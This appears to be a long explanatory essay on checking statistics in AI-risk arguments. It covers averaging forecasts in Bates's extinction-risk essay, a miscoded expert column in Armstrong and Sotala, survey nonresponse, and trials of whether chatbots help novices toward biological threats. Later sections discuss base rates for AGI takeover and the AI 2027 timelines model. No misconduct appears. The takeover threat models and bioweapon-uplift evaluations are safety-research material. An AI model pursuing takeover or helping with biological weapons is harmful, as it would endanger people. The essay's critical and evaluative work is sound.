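One commenter noticed that the example stops working when the coin decides a probability instead of a number of civilisations. Suppose heads means a 33% risk of extinction and tails means 3%. In 200 such worlds, about 100 would get heads. Of those, 33 would end in extinction, and so would 3 of the other 100. The total is 36 out of 200, or 18%, which is the arithmetic mean of 33% and 3%. The overall probability of an event that either happens or doesn't is the average of its possible probabilities.

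The alien example follows the same rule when we average probabilities. The chance of an empty sky is 100% if the coin landed tails and 0% if it landed heads, so the arithmetic mean is 50%. People were misled because they averaged the number of civilisations when they wanted to know the chance that there were none. Bates's synthetic estimates were already probabilities of the event that mattered, so the paper gave no reason to avoid their arithmetic mean.

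### Which average gives a betting probability

The contest had asked for probabilities at which somebody would be willing to bet. A commenter who worked for the foundation, but was not speaking for it, used two coin flips to argue that a geometric mean cannot produce such probabilities. The first coin is fair. If it lands heads, the second coin has a 99% chance of landing heads, and if it lands tails, the second coin has a 1% chance of landing heads. Before the first flip, the chance that the second will land heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean of 99% and 1%. The geometric mean is 9.9%. The geometric mean for tails is also 9.9%, so the two chances do not add up to 100%.

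This example used the wrong average, because Bates had taken the geometric mean of the odds, not of the probabilities. The odds here are 99 and 1/99, which multiply to 1, so their geometric mean is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. The mistake was easy to make because the essay mostly used the term "geometric mean" and mentioned odds only in a footnote. At least two other commenters made the same mistake. One of them withdrew a shortcut for finding the 1.6% without a simulation after learning that it did not apply to odds.

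The foundation employee agreed that odds were an improvement and came back with a better example. This time you win only if two coins both land heads. The first is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you have no idea which. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%. Someone offers to pay you $80 if you win and take $20 if you lose. At 25% you would gain $5 per game on average, so you should play. The geometric mean of the odds is:

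√(1/99 × 49/51) ≈ 0.0985

The commenter reported this as a probability of 9.85%, but 0.0985 is the odds. The probability is 0.0985 ÷ 1.0985, or about 9.0%. The slip doesn't affect the argument, because the bet is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 20%, and both figures are below that. Anyone who relied on the geometric mean would still turn down a good bet.

Another commenter found a problem using only the essay's own chart, which showed a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.66%, to the total risk, so the total cannot be 1.6%. The chart also showed a 13.04% chance of a risk between 3% and 7%, which adds at least 0.39 percentage points and raises the minimum to 3.05%, just above the contest's threshold. This may be the most useful check in the thread, since it takes a minute and requires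 no opinion about AI.

The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 synthetic estimates was 9.65%. Another commenter, Bates, realised that finding it didn't require a simulation. When a computer draws each answer independently, the mean of the products should be very close to the product of the means. Bates took the arithmetic mean of the answers to each question, multiplied the six means, and got 9.74%. Bates attributed the small difference to missing answers, though random sampling could also have caused it.

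The drop from almost 10% to the headline 1.6% is entirely due to the choice of mean. With arithmetic means, the spread of answers to each question makes no difference as long as their average stays the same. The essay correctly called 1.6% the geometric mean of the synthetic estimates. It then concluded that "the actual risk" was almost an order of magnitude lower than most experts thought, which does not follow.

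A commenter questioned the 18.7%, asking how the survey table and the headline could differ so much if both were geometric means of odds. Bates explained that the table averages people's answers to each question and then multiplies, while the headline multiplies first and then averages, and admitted that switching methods was "a tiny bit naughty". The order matters because taking the geometric mean of odds pulls an average towards the nearer extreme, 0% or 100%. This raised the averages for the separate questions, where many answers were close to 100%, and lowered the average of the multiplied estimates, most of which were close to 0%.

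### Keeping each person's answers together

The first commenter quoted in the thread objected to the mixing itself. Suppose Aida answers 10% to all six questions and Bjorn answers 99% to all six. Multiplying each person's answers gives a risk of one in a million for Aida and about 94% for Bjorn. If we think one of them is right but have no idea which, the risk is about 47%. A geometric mean of their odds gives 0.4%. The commenter said that using the geometric mean, or splitting the question into stages as Bates did, amounts to assuming that each of them is right about some stages and wrong about others. But people who disagree this much usually have an underlying reason that affects all their answers.

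The 0.4% does not quite describe what Bates did, because it keeps Aida's six answers together and Bjorn's six together. Bates's method would also mix them, and that brings the result down to 0.1%. The table compares five ways of combining the answers, for Aida and Bjorn and for the real survey:

| Method | Aida and Bjorn | Bates's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each question, then multiply | 21% | 18.7% |
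| Multiply each person's own answers, then arithmetic mean | 47% | 17.3% |
| Mix different people's answers, then arithmetic mean | 2.6% | 9.65% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Mix different people's answers, then geometric mean of odds | 0.1% | 1.6% |

We have the real figures for each person's own answers because another commenter proposed a test. If a person's answer to one question didn't help predict their answers to the others, mixing respondents would make no difference. Multiplying Alice's first answer by Bob's second would be like multiplying two of Alice's. Bates ran the comparison. Keeping each person's answers together gave an arithmetic mean of 17.3%, while mixing them gave roughly 9.65%. Some missing answers make the comparison inexact, but mixing had removed a correlation that almost doubled the mean.

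It is the mistake from the six safeguards again, with gloomy and cheerful respondents in place of hard and easy worlds.

Bates had warned in the essay that the method was "incredibly brittle" if the stages were correlated, and called this "unquestionably the strongest argument" against it. But Bates did not think the correlations were large enough to matter, and posted a table of them. The table showed more positive correlation than chance would produce, mostly involving the question of how hard it is to build safe AI. A commenter replied that Bates should have correlated the logarithms of the probabilities, since the method multiplies them. This was a good point, because going from 1% to 10% changes a product far more than going from 81% to 90%.

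Bates's own count suggests that answers below 10% were concentrated among a few people. Five people gave one such answer, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four, for a total of 19 out of about 250. If these answers had been distributed randomly among the 42 respondents, we would expect fewer than one person to have given three or more, but three people did.

After seeing the 17.3%, Bates estimated that correlation had lowered the result by about half and said this would not be a "showstopper" when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. That is fair if the goal is only to tell 1% from 10%, but harder to accept in an essay whose headline estimate was less than a factor of two below the contest's 3% threshold.

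Whether we should keep such a correlation depends on what causes it. The commenter who proposed the test thought mixing might help if the correlation came mainly from faulty reasoning, such as general pessimism that affects every answer. But if the correlation reflects how the world works, mixing loses information. Someone who thinks building safe AI is very hard has a reason to expect trouble at several later stages. And if we learn that Bjorn was wrong about the first stage, we should trust him less about the other five.

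The survey also asked people directly for the total risk, and the geometric mean of the odds from those answers was 23.2%. Bates thought this roughly matched the 18.7% and took it as a sign that people's answers were consistent. But the 18.7% comes from averaging each question first. If we instead multiply each person's six answers and then pool the products in the same way as the direct answers, we get 2.3%, a tenth of what the same people said when asked directly. Some of them must have given answers to the separate questions that multiply to far less than their own overall estimate. The multiple-stage fallacy is one possible reason. The geometric mean magnifies the gap because it gives so much weight to the smallest products.

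### Dropping the extreme answers

If a few very low answers can have such a large effect, it is worth recalculating the result without them. A commenter suggested this test after seeing that Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters, had dropped the highest and lowest of its seven forecasts at each step when estimating the risk of nuclear war. The commenter thought there was more reason to do this with an open survey, since some respondents might have been careless, unused to giving probabilities or confused by the questions.

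When Bates removed the top and bottom 10% of the answers to each question, about four at each end, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Removing the high answers can't have had much effect, since multiplying by 99% barely changes a product. The headline figure of 1.6% had therefore depended heavily on about four low answers per question. Bates called this sensitivity to outliers an important limitation that the essay had "totally overlooked".

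If an estimate more than quadruples when the author leaves out the most extreme answers, readers need to know that before they quote it. Trimming does not prove that 7% is right, because the people who gave the low answers may have been the best informed. Whether to keep their answers is a dispute about inputs. Low-risk results also remained common after trimming, though the very lowest mostly disappeared.

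A small decision about data cleaning had a similar effect. A geometric mean of odds is unusable if anyone answers 0%, which makes the whole mean zero, or 100%, which has infinite odds. Bates therefore changed 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%, so a person who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%. The essay admits that this was inelegant but says it would not materially affect the results. Replacing a single 0% with 0.1% instead of 1% would have lowered the headline figure by about 5% of its value while hardly changing the arithmetic mean, so a handful of zeros could have mattered.

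### Bates's defence of the distribution

Bates mainly replied that the commenters were arguing about the less important half of the essay. The essay's slogan was "means are misleading", and it recommended looking at the whole distribution. Bates saw reasonable arguments for both means and only weakly preferred the geometric mean.

In the thread, Bates gave the example of someone who buys a house after learning that homes in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then reveals that the chance is 50% for houses wired by an electrician called Smith and about 1% for all the others. The owner should sell the house or replace the wiring if Smith did it, and can otherwise save money on insurance. No house in the area has a 10% risk, so the owner should first find out who did the wiring.

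A two-stage example shows how this could apply to AI. Suppose each stage has a probability of either 3% or 33%, and all four combinations are equally likely. Three of them give an overall probability below 1%, and the fourth gives about 11%. The arithmetic mean is 3.2%, which is not close to any of them. Bates concluded that funders should spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world, and should prepare a separate strategy for each.

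This is a good reason to investigate, but not to use a different number in the meantime. Until the owner finds out about Smith, a fair premium for this year's fire insurance is still based on a 10% risk. The foundation employee made a similar point about grants, saying that the Future Fund already considered distributions when it compared costs and benefits, but still needed the arithmetic mean to decide how much to spend.

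Other commenters doubted that the survey had measured a distribution of worlds. One imagined two respondents. The first is certain that a coin flip in 2040 will decide whether humanity survives. The second thinks it equally likely that AI is easy to control, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard to control, with a 1% chance. They have different views about what kind of world we live in, but both will write 50% on the survey, and nobody can recover the difference from their answers. The spread in Bates's chart shows how much people disagreed, which may have little to do with how much the risk varies between possible worlds.

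The foundation employee added that there are many ways to divide up the same risk. Picture a game with several urns in which the player ends up with a dangerous ball one time in ten. We can describe this as an even chance of a 9.9% or a 10.1% risk, an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk, or a 10% chance of near-certain danger and a 90% chance of near-certain safety. All of these can be accurate. A useful description separates what we can't change from what we can, as the builder's story does with Smith's wiring, but the survey had no question about that distinction.

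### What Bates changed, conceded and kept

Bates answered nearly everyone, usually within the thread and often with a new calculation. The essay changed in three places:

- "Geometric mean" became "geometric mean of odds" throughout.
- Several claims about "AI Catastrophe" became claims about catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, after a commenter complained that the originals were too strong.
- A footnote had said that the geometric mean gives fair betting odds under certain scoring rules. Commenters questioned it, and Bates added a note saying "I have no idea what I mean to say here, please ignore it".

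In the comments, Bates also conceded that correlation and outliers affected the results, that the survey table and the headline estimate used different methods, and that the arithmetic mean was defensible. The post still opens with 1.6% as its "best estimate", and the 17.3% and 7% figures appear only in the comments. A copy on the website of Open Philanthropy, which later gave the essay a prize, has none of the three corrections, though it may be an earlier draft.

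The following year Bates used the same survey in a second essay, about what would happen if researchers might learn to make AI safe before a catastrophe. It set each probability to its mean and started from a risk of 9.8%. Bates said this was done to show that the new result did not depend on a fancy sampling technique, not because the 1.6% had been wrong. Still, Bates had derived two very different starting points from the same 42 people's answers.

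The thread also helped in small ways. Bates's computer could not calculate the 5,000th root needed for the geometric mean, so the essay used an approximation. A commenter explained the usual solution, which is to add up the logarithms, divide by 5,000 and convert the result back.

### The wider dispute about pooling forecasts

Bates had reason to use the geometric mean of odds, which the researcher Jaime Sevilla had recommended on the EA Forum in 2021 as the default way to pool forecasts. Several people objected in the comments, including Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paradox paper.

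Sevilla's three main arguments for the geometric mean of odds were that it had beaten both the arithmetic mean and the median in two large tests on real forecasts, that it copes well with extreme predictions, and that it responds consistently to new evidence. The last argument is easier to follow with an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which argues for the other side. Two experts estimate the probability of some event. One says 1%, the other says 10%, and you don't know which to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, and the arithmetic mean gives 5.5%.

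Now suppose both experts learn something that is ten times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Each expert's odds go up tenfold, and so does the geometric mean of their odds, which raises the pooled probability from 3.2% to 25%. You get the same answer whether you pool their forecasts before or after the news. With the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, you get 31% if you pool after the news but 37% if you pool first and then adjust.

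The inconsistency comes from keeping the experts' weights fixed, not from the arithmetic mean itself. If one of the experts is right and you don't know which, the news should also change how much you trust each of them. The expert who said 10% had given the news a higher probability, so that expert should get more weight afterwards. With the new weights, pooling after the news also gives 37%.

The geometric mean has a consistency problem of its own when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose two experts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. The first divides it into 1% for an AI that escapes control and 9% for one that people misuse, and the second does the reverse. To pool the three outcomes geometrically, we take the geometric mean of the probabilities for each one (3%, 3% and 90%) and scale the results to add up to 100%. This gives a total chance of catastrophe of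 6.25%, although both experts said 10%. If we pool only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", we get 10%. The arithmetic mean gives 10% either way.

The test results are less clear-cut than Sevilla's summary suggests. In one of the two large datasets, the geometric mean of probabilities did even better than the geometric mean of odds. In a small 1978 experiment, 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, and the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds performed about equally well. These tests used questions whose answers the researchers could look up, and judging a method takes many such questions. The tests are weak evidence about how to pool forecasts of the risk of human extinction, where the forecasts can differ by a factor of a thousand and nobody can check the result.

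Later work complicated the choice. Pooled forecasts are often too cautious, because each forecaster knows something the others don't. One remedy, called extremizing, is to push the pooled figure further from 50%. Sevilla was initially unsure whether this worked or merely happened to fit past data. A 2021 paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden provided a theoretical argument for extremizing and a way to decide how far to push, and Sevilla then tentatively recommended it as the default.

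It would be risky to extremize an AI risk estimate without thinking. Doubling the log odds turns a pooled 10% into 1.2%. That makes sense if several people have independent reasons to think the risk is low, but if they all read the same forum posts, it makes them look more certain than they are. Sevilla advised against extremizing predictions that one person has made using different approaches.

The two sides agree more than the titles of their posts suggest. One of Sevilla's supporters accepted that the arithmetic mean is exactly right when one of the estimates is correct and you don't know which. Sevilla came to recommend the arithmetic mean for pooling models with mutually exclusive assumptions, but still recommended the geometric mean of odds for pooling the estimates of experts who have each considered everything they know, including the other experts' arguments.

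By that rule, Bates should have used the arithmetic mean for the synthetic estimates. The essay describes them as possible worlds, only one of which can be real. They also weren't carefully considered forecasts, because hardly any of them represented an actual person's views.

### Choosing a mean

Someone checking a pooled estimate can go through the following steps:

1. Multiply each person's own answers before averaging across people. If the survey also asked for the total directly, compare the two.
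2. Decide what the totals describe. If they are the risks in different possible worlds, or come from models that cannot all be right, take the arithmetic mean and give more weight to the likelier ones.
3. If they are different people's considered views on the same question, the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default, provided that nobody answered 0% or 100%.
4. Calculate the other mean as well, then drop the highest and lowest tenth of the answers and calculate both again. If the results differ by more than a factor of two, publish all of them.

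If each person's answers in Bates's survey are multiplied together, the arithmetic mean of the results is 17.3%. People also estimated the total risk directly. Those estimates are the nearest thing to a considered view, and their geometric mean of odds is 23.2%. These 42 people may all have been wrong about AI, but neither figure supports the claim that, properly averaged, they believed the risk was 1.6%.

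## Checking base rates and comparison groups

Bates's critics could recalculate everything from 42 people's answers, but no recalculation could show whether those were the right 42 people to ask. A figure can be correct and still mislead because it describes the wrong group or lacks a comparison. Four questions help to find this kind of problem:

- Compared with what? A result for people who used an AI system means little without a result for similar people who didn't.
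- Counted how? Check what the author counted as a success, an extinction or an expert.
- In which group? A base rate comes from a set of past cases, and someone chose them.
- Who was left out? Some people never receive a survey, some ignore it, and some drop out of a study halfway through.

Suppose a newspaper accurately reports that 30 out of 100 beginners learned to pick a lock using a chatbot. If 27 out of another 100 beginners managed it with only a search engine, the chatbot added 3 percentage points, which could easily be luck. If only 10 managed it, the chatbot tripled the success rate.

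### The missing column of experts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities. They reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and concluded that there was no sign of experts adding anything. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The paper appeared in an edited volume of conference proceedings, and the finding stood for about four years.

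Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, then noticed that the published spreadsheet did not say who was an expert. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained what had probably happened. Eight columns in the spreadsheet recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, such as by a causal model or a philosophical argument. One column, "expert authority", applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matched the paper's numbers of experts and non-experts.

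But "expert authority" described a type of argument, not a type of person. As far as Grace could tell from the context, the column had divided people like this:

| | Marked "expert authority" | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Relied on their own intuition | Gave a model or an argument |
| Non-experts | Relied on what experts said | Relied on something else |

An AI researcher who explained a prediction carefully could therefore end up among the "non-experts". Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions. Similar predictions from two groups are less surprising when some people belong to both.

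Readers had come close to finding the problem in 2012. In the LessWrong thread *How We're Predicting AI*, one commenter called the criticism of experts the weak part of a good paper. Another remembered that many of the non-experts had based their predictions on what experts said, which is something the misread column recorded. Someone replied that they remembered it differently, but that the other commenter had probably seen more of the data. The thread linked to the spreadsheet, but nobody mentioned looking for the expert column. Much of the discussion was about whether machines could be conscious.

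When a reader asked Grace how she had spotted the mistake, she couldn't remember exactly. She had used the data for a lot of other work. She guessed that she had wanted to repeat the comparison without some entries and couldn't find the column she needed.

Armstrong supplied new figures, with the predictions sorted by who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
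|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Grace thought the groups looked fairly different, but Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with groups of just 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 50% in the fourth row may represent only four predictions.

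If those are the right sizes, we can combine the two groups of researchers and compare them with everyone else. About 37% of the researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, against 35% of the others'. On that measure the original finding looks right after all, because the optimism of the AGI researchers and the caution of the other AI researchers cancel out. But only 17% of the researchers' predictions were for more than 75 years ahead, against 30% of the others'. The paper had made a definite error, but correcting it does not settle whether experts' predictions differ from other people's.

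In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala accepted the correction. A misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant had led to a flawed conclusion in the paper. He was embarrassed, but proud that he and Armstrong had published the data that let someone catch the mistake. After some readers took the error to discredit the whole paper, he added that other evidence against expert forecasts still stood: experts disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and psychological research suggested that expertise would be hard to develop in this area.

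The paper had used the same column to pick out the experts who disagreed, so its point about disagreement needed checking too. That point still seems to hold, since in Armstrong's new figures about a quarter of the AI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and nearly as many were for more than 75.

Sotala added a note about the mistake to his list of publications, but a copy of the paper on Open Philanthropy's website still has the finding in its abstract, with no correction beside it. Anyone who quotes from that copy could repeat the claim without knowing about the mistake. Nobody seems to have counted how many later authors have repeated the claim.

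### Who gets asked and who replies

A survey can mislead even with every respondent in the right column, if the people who reply differ from those who don't. In 2021, Rob Bensinger, the commenter who thought Carlsmith's 5% was far too low, surveyed about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked for the probability that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety. The median answer was 20% and the mean was 30%. He also asked for the probability that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. For that question, the median was 30% and the mean was 40%.

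People who think AI is harmless seldom choose a career in preventing AI disasters, so the recipients probably leaned towards worry. Of the 117 recipients, 73 didn't answer. If those 73 would have averaged 10% on the question about safety research, the mean for all 117 would be about 17.5%. If they would have averaged 40%, it would be about 36%. We can't tell from the replies which is closer. Bensinger's survey is useful evidence of what some people in the field believed, but quoting it as the view of "AI experts" attributes those beliefs to a different group.

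AI Impacts has surveyed a broader group, people who had published at leading AI conferences. Its 2022 survey received 738 responses, a response rate of about 17%. The 2023 survey, which produced the 5% median in the first section, received 2,778 responses, but the response rate fell to about 15%. A larger sample reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct for any differences between the people who reply and those who don't.

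Suppose 40% of respondents say that the risk of extinction is at least 10%. With a 15% response rate, those respondents make up 6 of every 100 researchers contacted. The true share among all 100 is 6% if none of the 85 who ignored the survey agree, and 91% if they all do. The real figure is very unlikely to be near either end, but only assumptions about those 85 can narrow the range.

Critics of the surveys suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts paid respondents and revealed little in the invitation about the questions. These are sensible precautions, but we still can't tell from them what non-respondents believed.

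After the 2022 survey, campaigners claimed that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that this "half" was fewer than a hundred people, because only about a fifth of the 738 respondents had answered that question.

The wording of the question also mattered. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in any way, but 10% for the same outcome caused by a failure to control AI, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves, but the comparison gives some idea of how much wording or chance can move a median.

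### A risk study with nobody using a search engine

In 2023 researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that some future AI models might be too dangerous to release for anyone to download and modify, partly because they might help people make biological weapons. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) followed every citation the researchers gave on that subject.

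Several led to the same experiment, in which students without advanced scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. The chatbots gave some worrying answers, but the researchers had not asked a similar group of students to try the same task with a search engine, so the experiment could not show how much the chatbots added. In a newer study, people with some training in biology used two versions of an openly released model. The researchers had found all the relevant information in public sources themselves, but they also hadn't tested how much of it the participants could find without the model.

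Many commenters agreed that the comparison was missing. One of the newer study's authors said in the thread that the team had considered a search-engine group and decided against it. The author accepted that the study did not show that current models significantly increase the risk for non-experts, but maintained that future models would. That forecast may well be true, but the experiment adds little support for it.

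The team had already revised the paper by then, after readers objected that the researchers had trained one version of the model on published virology papers and then blamed the model for what it knew. In the revision, the researchers wrote that this training had made practically no difference. As 1a3orn pointed out, they reported no experiment comparing the model with and without the training, so the correction lacked a comparison too.

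Replies to *Propaganda or Science* also found faults in the post itself. 1a3orn had suggested that policy groups wanted to ban open models because of this research, but the policy paper had a footnote saying that it did not claim existing models were too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the post should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, though the paper did cite the two experiments in support of its recommendations. 1a3orn also wrote that AI policy experts had praised the paper. A commenter replied that all four of those experts were its co-authors, and one of the co-authors added that none of them had called it good. The same co-author thought the criticism of the biological evidence was valid.

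Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much effect the chatbots had, if any. A commenter under the EA Forum post *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* mentioned that two research organisations, RAND and Gryphon Scientific, were already writing up an experiment with an internet-only group, so 1a3orn's post did not prompt that experiment.

### A comparison group and a disputed correction

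OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) included the comparison that 1a3orn wanted. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students. It randomly gave half of each group internet access alone and the other half internet access plus GPT-4, its best large language model (LLM) at the time. Independent specialists scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. OpenAI reported that none of the differences were statistically significant.

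A difference usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The more tests a researcher runs, the more likely at least one is to pass by chance. OpenAI measured five things on five tasks in two groups of people, which makes 50 possible comparisons. If there were no real differences and the 50 tests were independent, there would be a 92% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With 50 tests, the threshold for each result would be 0.1%.

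According to a footnote in the study, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus focused on this footnote. He argued that the correction for multiple comparisons is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas this study was meant to find out whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. He also said that with 25 people in each group, a failure to find a significant difference was poor evidence that there was none.

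Marcus was right that a single planned test of total accuracy would not need the correction. But if OpenAI had singled out accuracy after seeing the results for all five measures, the correction would have been necessary. He also complained that OpenAI had not reported exact p-values, which would have let readers apply their own threshold.

Some of his other arguments were weaker. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks in one analysis, and he compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results were not independent. If chance had put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would probably have done better on every task. He also noted that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 had no effect and the same five people would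 have reached that score anyway, chance would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

Marcus thought the results showed that experts were the people to worry about, and one of his readers concluded that experts benefit more from GPT-4 than beginners do. But OpenAI had given the experts a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version, which sometimes refused. The gap between 0.88 and 0.25 could be due to differences between the participants, the models or both.

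After a LessWrong commenter quoted the criticism, someone who had summarised the study as finding no effect added a note to their post. Walsh (2024) described the dispute in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writing that without the correction "the results would have been statistically significant". This claim was broader than the footnote, which mentioned only total accuracy. OpenAI still says on its page that none of the results were significant, but adds that ordinary significance tests suit this subject badly because missing a real danger may be worse than a false alarm.

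### What newer trials have found

Two trials published in 2026 compared beginners who had AI models with beginners who had only the internet, and their results depend on what the researchers counted as success. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested participants on biology problems solvable at a computer. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and the researchers were fairly confident that the true ratio was between 2.6 and 6.9. Beginners with AI models also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. But the experts had no AI models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so that result depends partly on how long the beginners had.

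In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 beginners into two groups, one with AI models and one without, and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of practical laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models finished the main sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that AI cut the success rate by three quarters or made it 2.6 times as high. However, people with AI models tended to get further through the individual tasks.

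In the same trial, the significance of one result depends on who is counted. In one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. These figures count the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Without them, the rates are 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference is significant. The full count is safer because it keeps the randomly assigned groups intact, while the people who stayed to the end with AI help may differ from those who stayed without it.

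The results do not contradict each other, because Zhang and colleagues measured answers to questions, while Hong and colleagues measured what people could do in a laboratory. Both trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and today's models are considerably stronger.

### When every base rate is correct

Nobody can run a controlled trial of superhuman AI taking over the world, so some forecasters look for past events that resemble it. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects dozens of base rates from groups of such events, known as reference classes.

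One of the classes was the arrival of an unusually intelligent species. About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out soon after humans reached them. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knew, none of the others had caused an extinction. The average for a great ape is therefore 50% divided by eight. Freitas-Groff also repeated the calculation for all primates, and for genera, which are groups of closely related species:

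| Which animals count as intelligent newcomers | Average share of megafauna species lost | Average share of megafauna genera lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% | 67% |
| Great apes | 6.25% | 16.8% |
| Primates | 0.11% | 0.93% |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the answers range from 0.11% to 67%. Still other reference classes gave average rates over 50 years of 0.005% for known extinction threats such as asteroids, 2.3% for serious defects in products such as cars, and 3.9% for inventions that had once looked threatening. Overall, Freitas-Groff put the chance of human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

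In the EA Forum thread on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a reader suggested adding the other human species that were alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. Freitas-Groff thought we might have driven one out of about 18 to extinction, or roughly 6%. That count depends on how much the climate was to blame and on whether a species that interbred with ours counts as extinct. Freitas-Groff considered the figure too uncertain to include, but gave extra weight to the more general class of intelligent species. Another commenter rejected the whole approach, arguing that AGI could threaten all life on Earth in ways that no past species or invention had.

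Commenters discussed which classes to use, but none pointed out an arithmetic error in the summary. For the share of the economy that AI might control, it lists a minimum of 34.3%, a maximum of 69.3% and an arithmetic mean of 30.5%, but a mean cannot be lower than the minimum. In another row, about current AI systems killing everyone, the geometric mean is higher than the maximum. The economy error probably affects the headline estimate that AI would control 16% to 26% of human resources, because the calculation includes the economy row.

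Arithmetic cannot settle which reference class to use. Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps responding with a new comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replied that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, someone who is very worried about AI probably gives a lot of weight to what humans did to other animals.

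The manager of the mountain clinic also had to choose between national and mountain base rates, but could check which had better predicted power cuts in past winters. Forecasters of superhuman AI have no past cases to check, though they can still explain which features of AI make a reference class relevant and choose the class before looking up its rate.

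## Rerunning a forecasting model with extreme inputs

A forecaster who extends a trend with a computer program can publish the program, and readers can then do more than argue about comparisons. They can test it in five steps:

1. Download the code and run it unchanged, to confirm that it gives the published result.
2. Write out the equation that the code uses, since the report may describe a different one.
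3. Change one input to an absurd value and see whether the output moves as far as it should.
4. Run the model backwards and compare the result with what has already happened.
5. Check that the graphs in the report came from the model.

The absurd value helps because a fault that shifts an ordinary forecast by a few months is hard to see. A route planner that gives four hours for the drive from Leeds to London may well be right, but if it gives four and a half hours from the Moon, the starting point is barely affecting the answer.

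### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, AI outclasses human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. To support those dates, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) modelled in *Timelines Forecast* when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

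Readers mostly tested the simpler of their two models, which extends METR's time horizons until they are long enough for such a system. Its main inputs were:

| Input | Central value |
|---|---|
| Time horizon in early 2025, at 80% success | 15 minutes |
| Time horizon that a superhuman coder needs | Lifland: 10 years; Jurkovic: 1.5 months |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months (range 2.5 to 9) |
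| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Lifland: 45%; Jurkovic: 40% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months |
| Companies' lead over their own public models | 1.2 months |

In most of the other runs of the simulation, every doubling took the same time, which is exponential growth. In the remaining 10%, each doubling took longer than the last. The program also assumed that AI would speed up AI research as it improved. With Lifland's inputs, the median forecast was August 2027. The more complicated model gave December 2028, and Lifland's personal median, which allowed for factors outside both models, was 2030.

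### A curve that reaches infinity

Growth is superexponential, or faster than exponential, when each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic described their version in words, and in June 2025 the blogger titotal turned that description into an equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

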